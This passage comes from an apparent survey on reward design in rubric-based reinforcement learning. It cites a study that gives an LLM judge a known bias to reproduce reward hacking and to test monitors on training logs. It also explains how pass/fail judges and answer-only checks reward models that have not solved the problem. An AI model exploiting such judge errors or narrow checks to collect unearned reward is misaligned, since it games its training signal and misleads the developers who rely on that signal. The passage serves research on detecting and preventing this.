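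In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge a known bias. This lets them see when the model starts to exploit the bias and test whether an automatic monitor detects the exploitation from the training logs.

### Passing without solving the problem

Going back to pass-or-fail rewards doesn't remove the problem, because a model can exploit those too. In the rubric experiments, the judge gave each criterion a pass or a fail, and many of the undeserved credits came from wrong verdicts on single criteria, not from adding partial scores together. A judge with only one criterion could make the same mistakes, and each undeserved pass would then give the model the full reward.

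A check can also be accurate but too narrow. If a program checks only the final answer to a maths problem, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound proof. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses passes a quarter of the time, and GRPO then makes whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess more likely. The survey of rubrics describes work that penalises unsound steps in mathematical reasoning, so that two solutions with the same correct answer can get different rewards.
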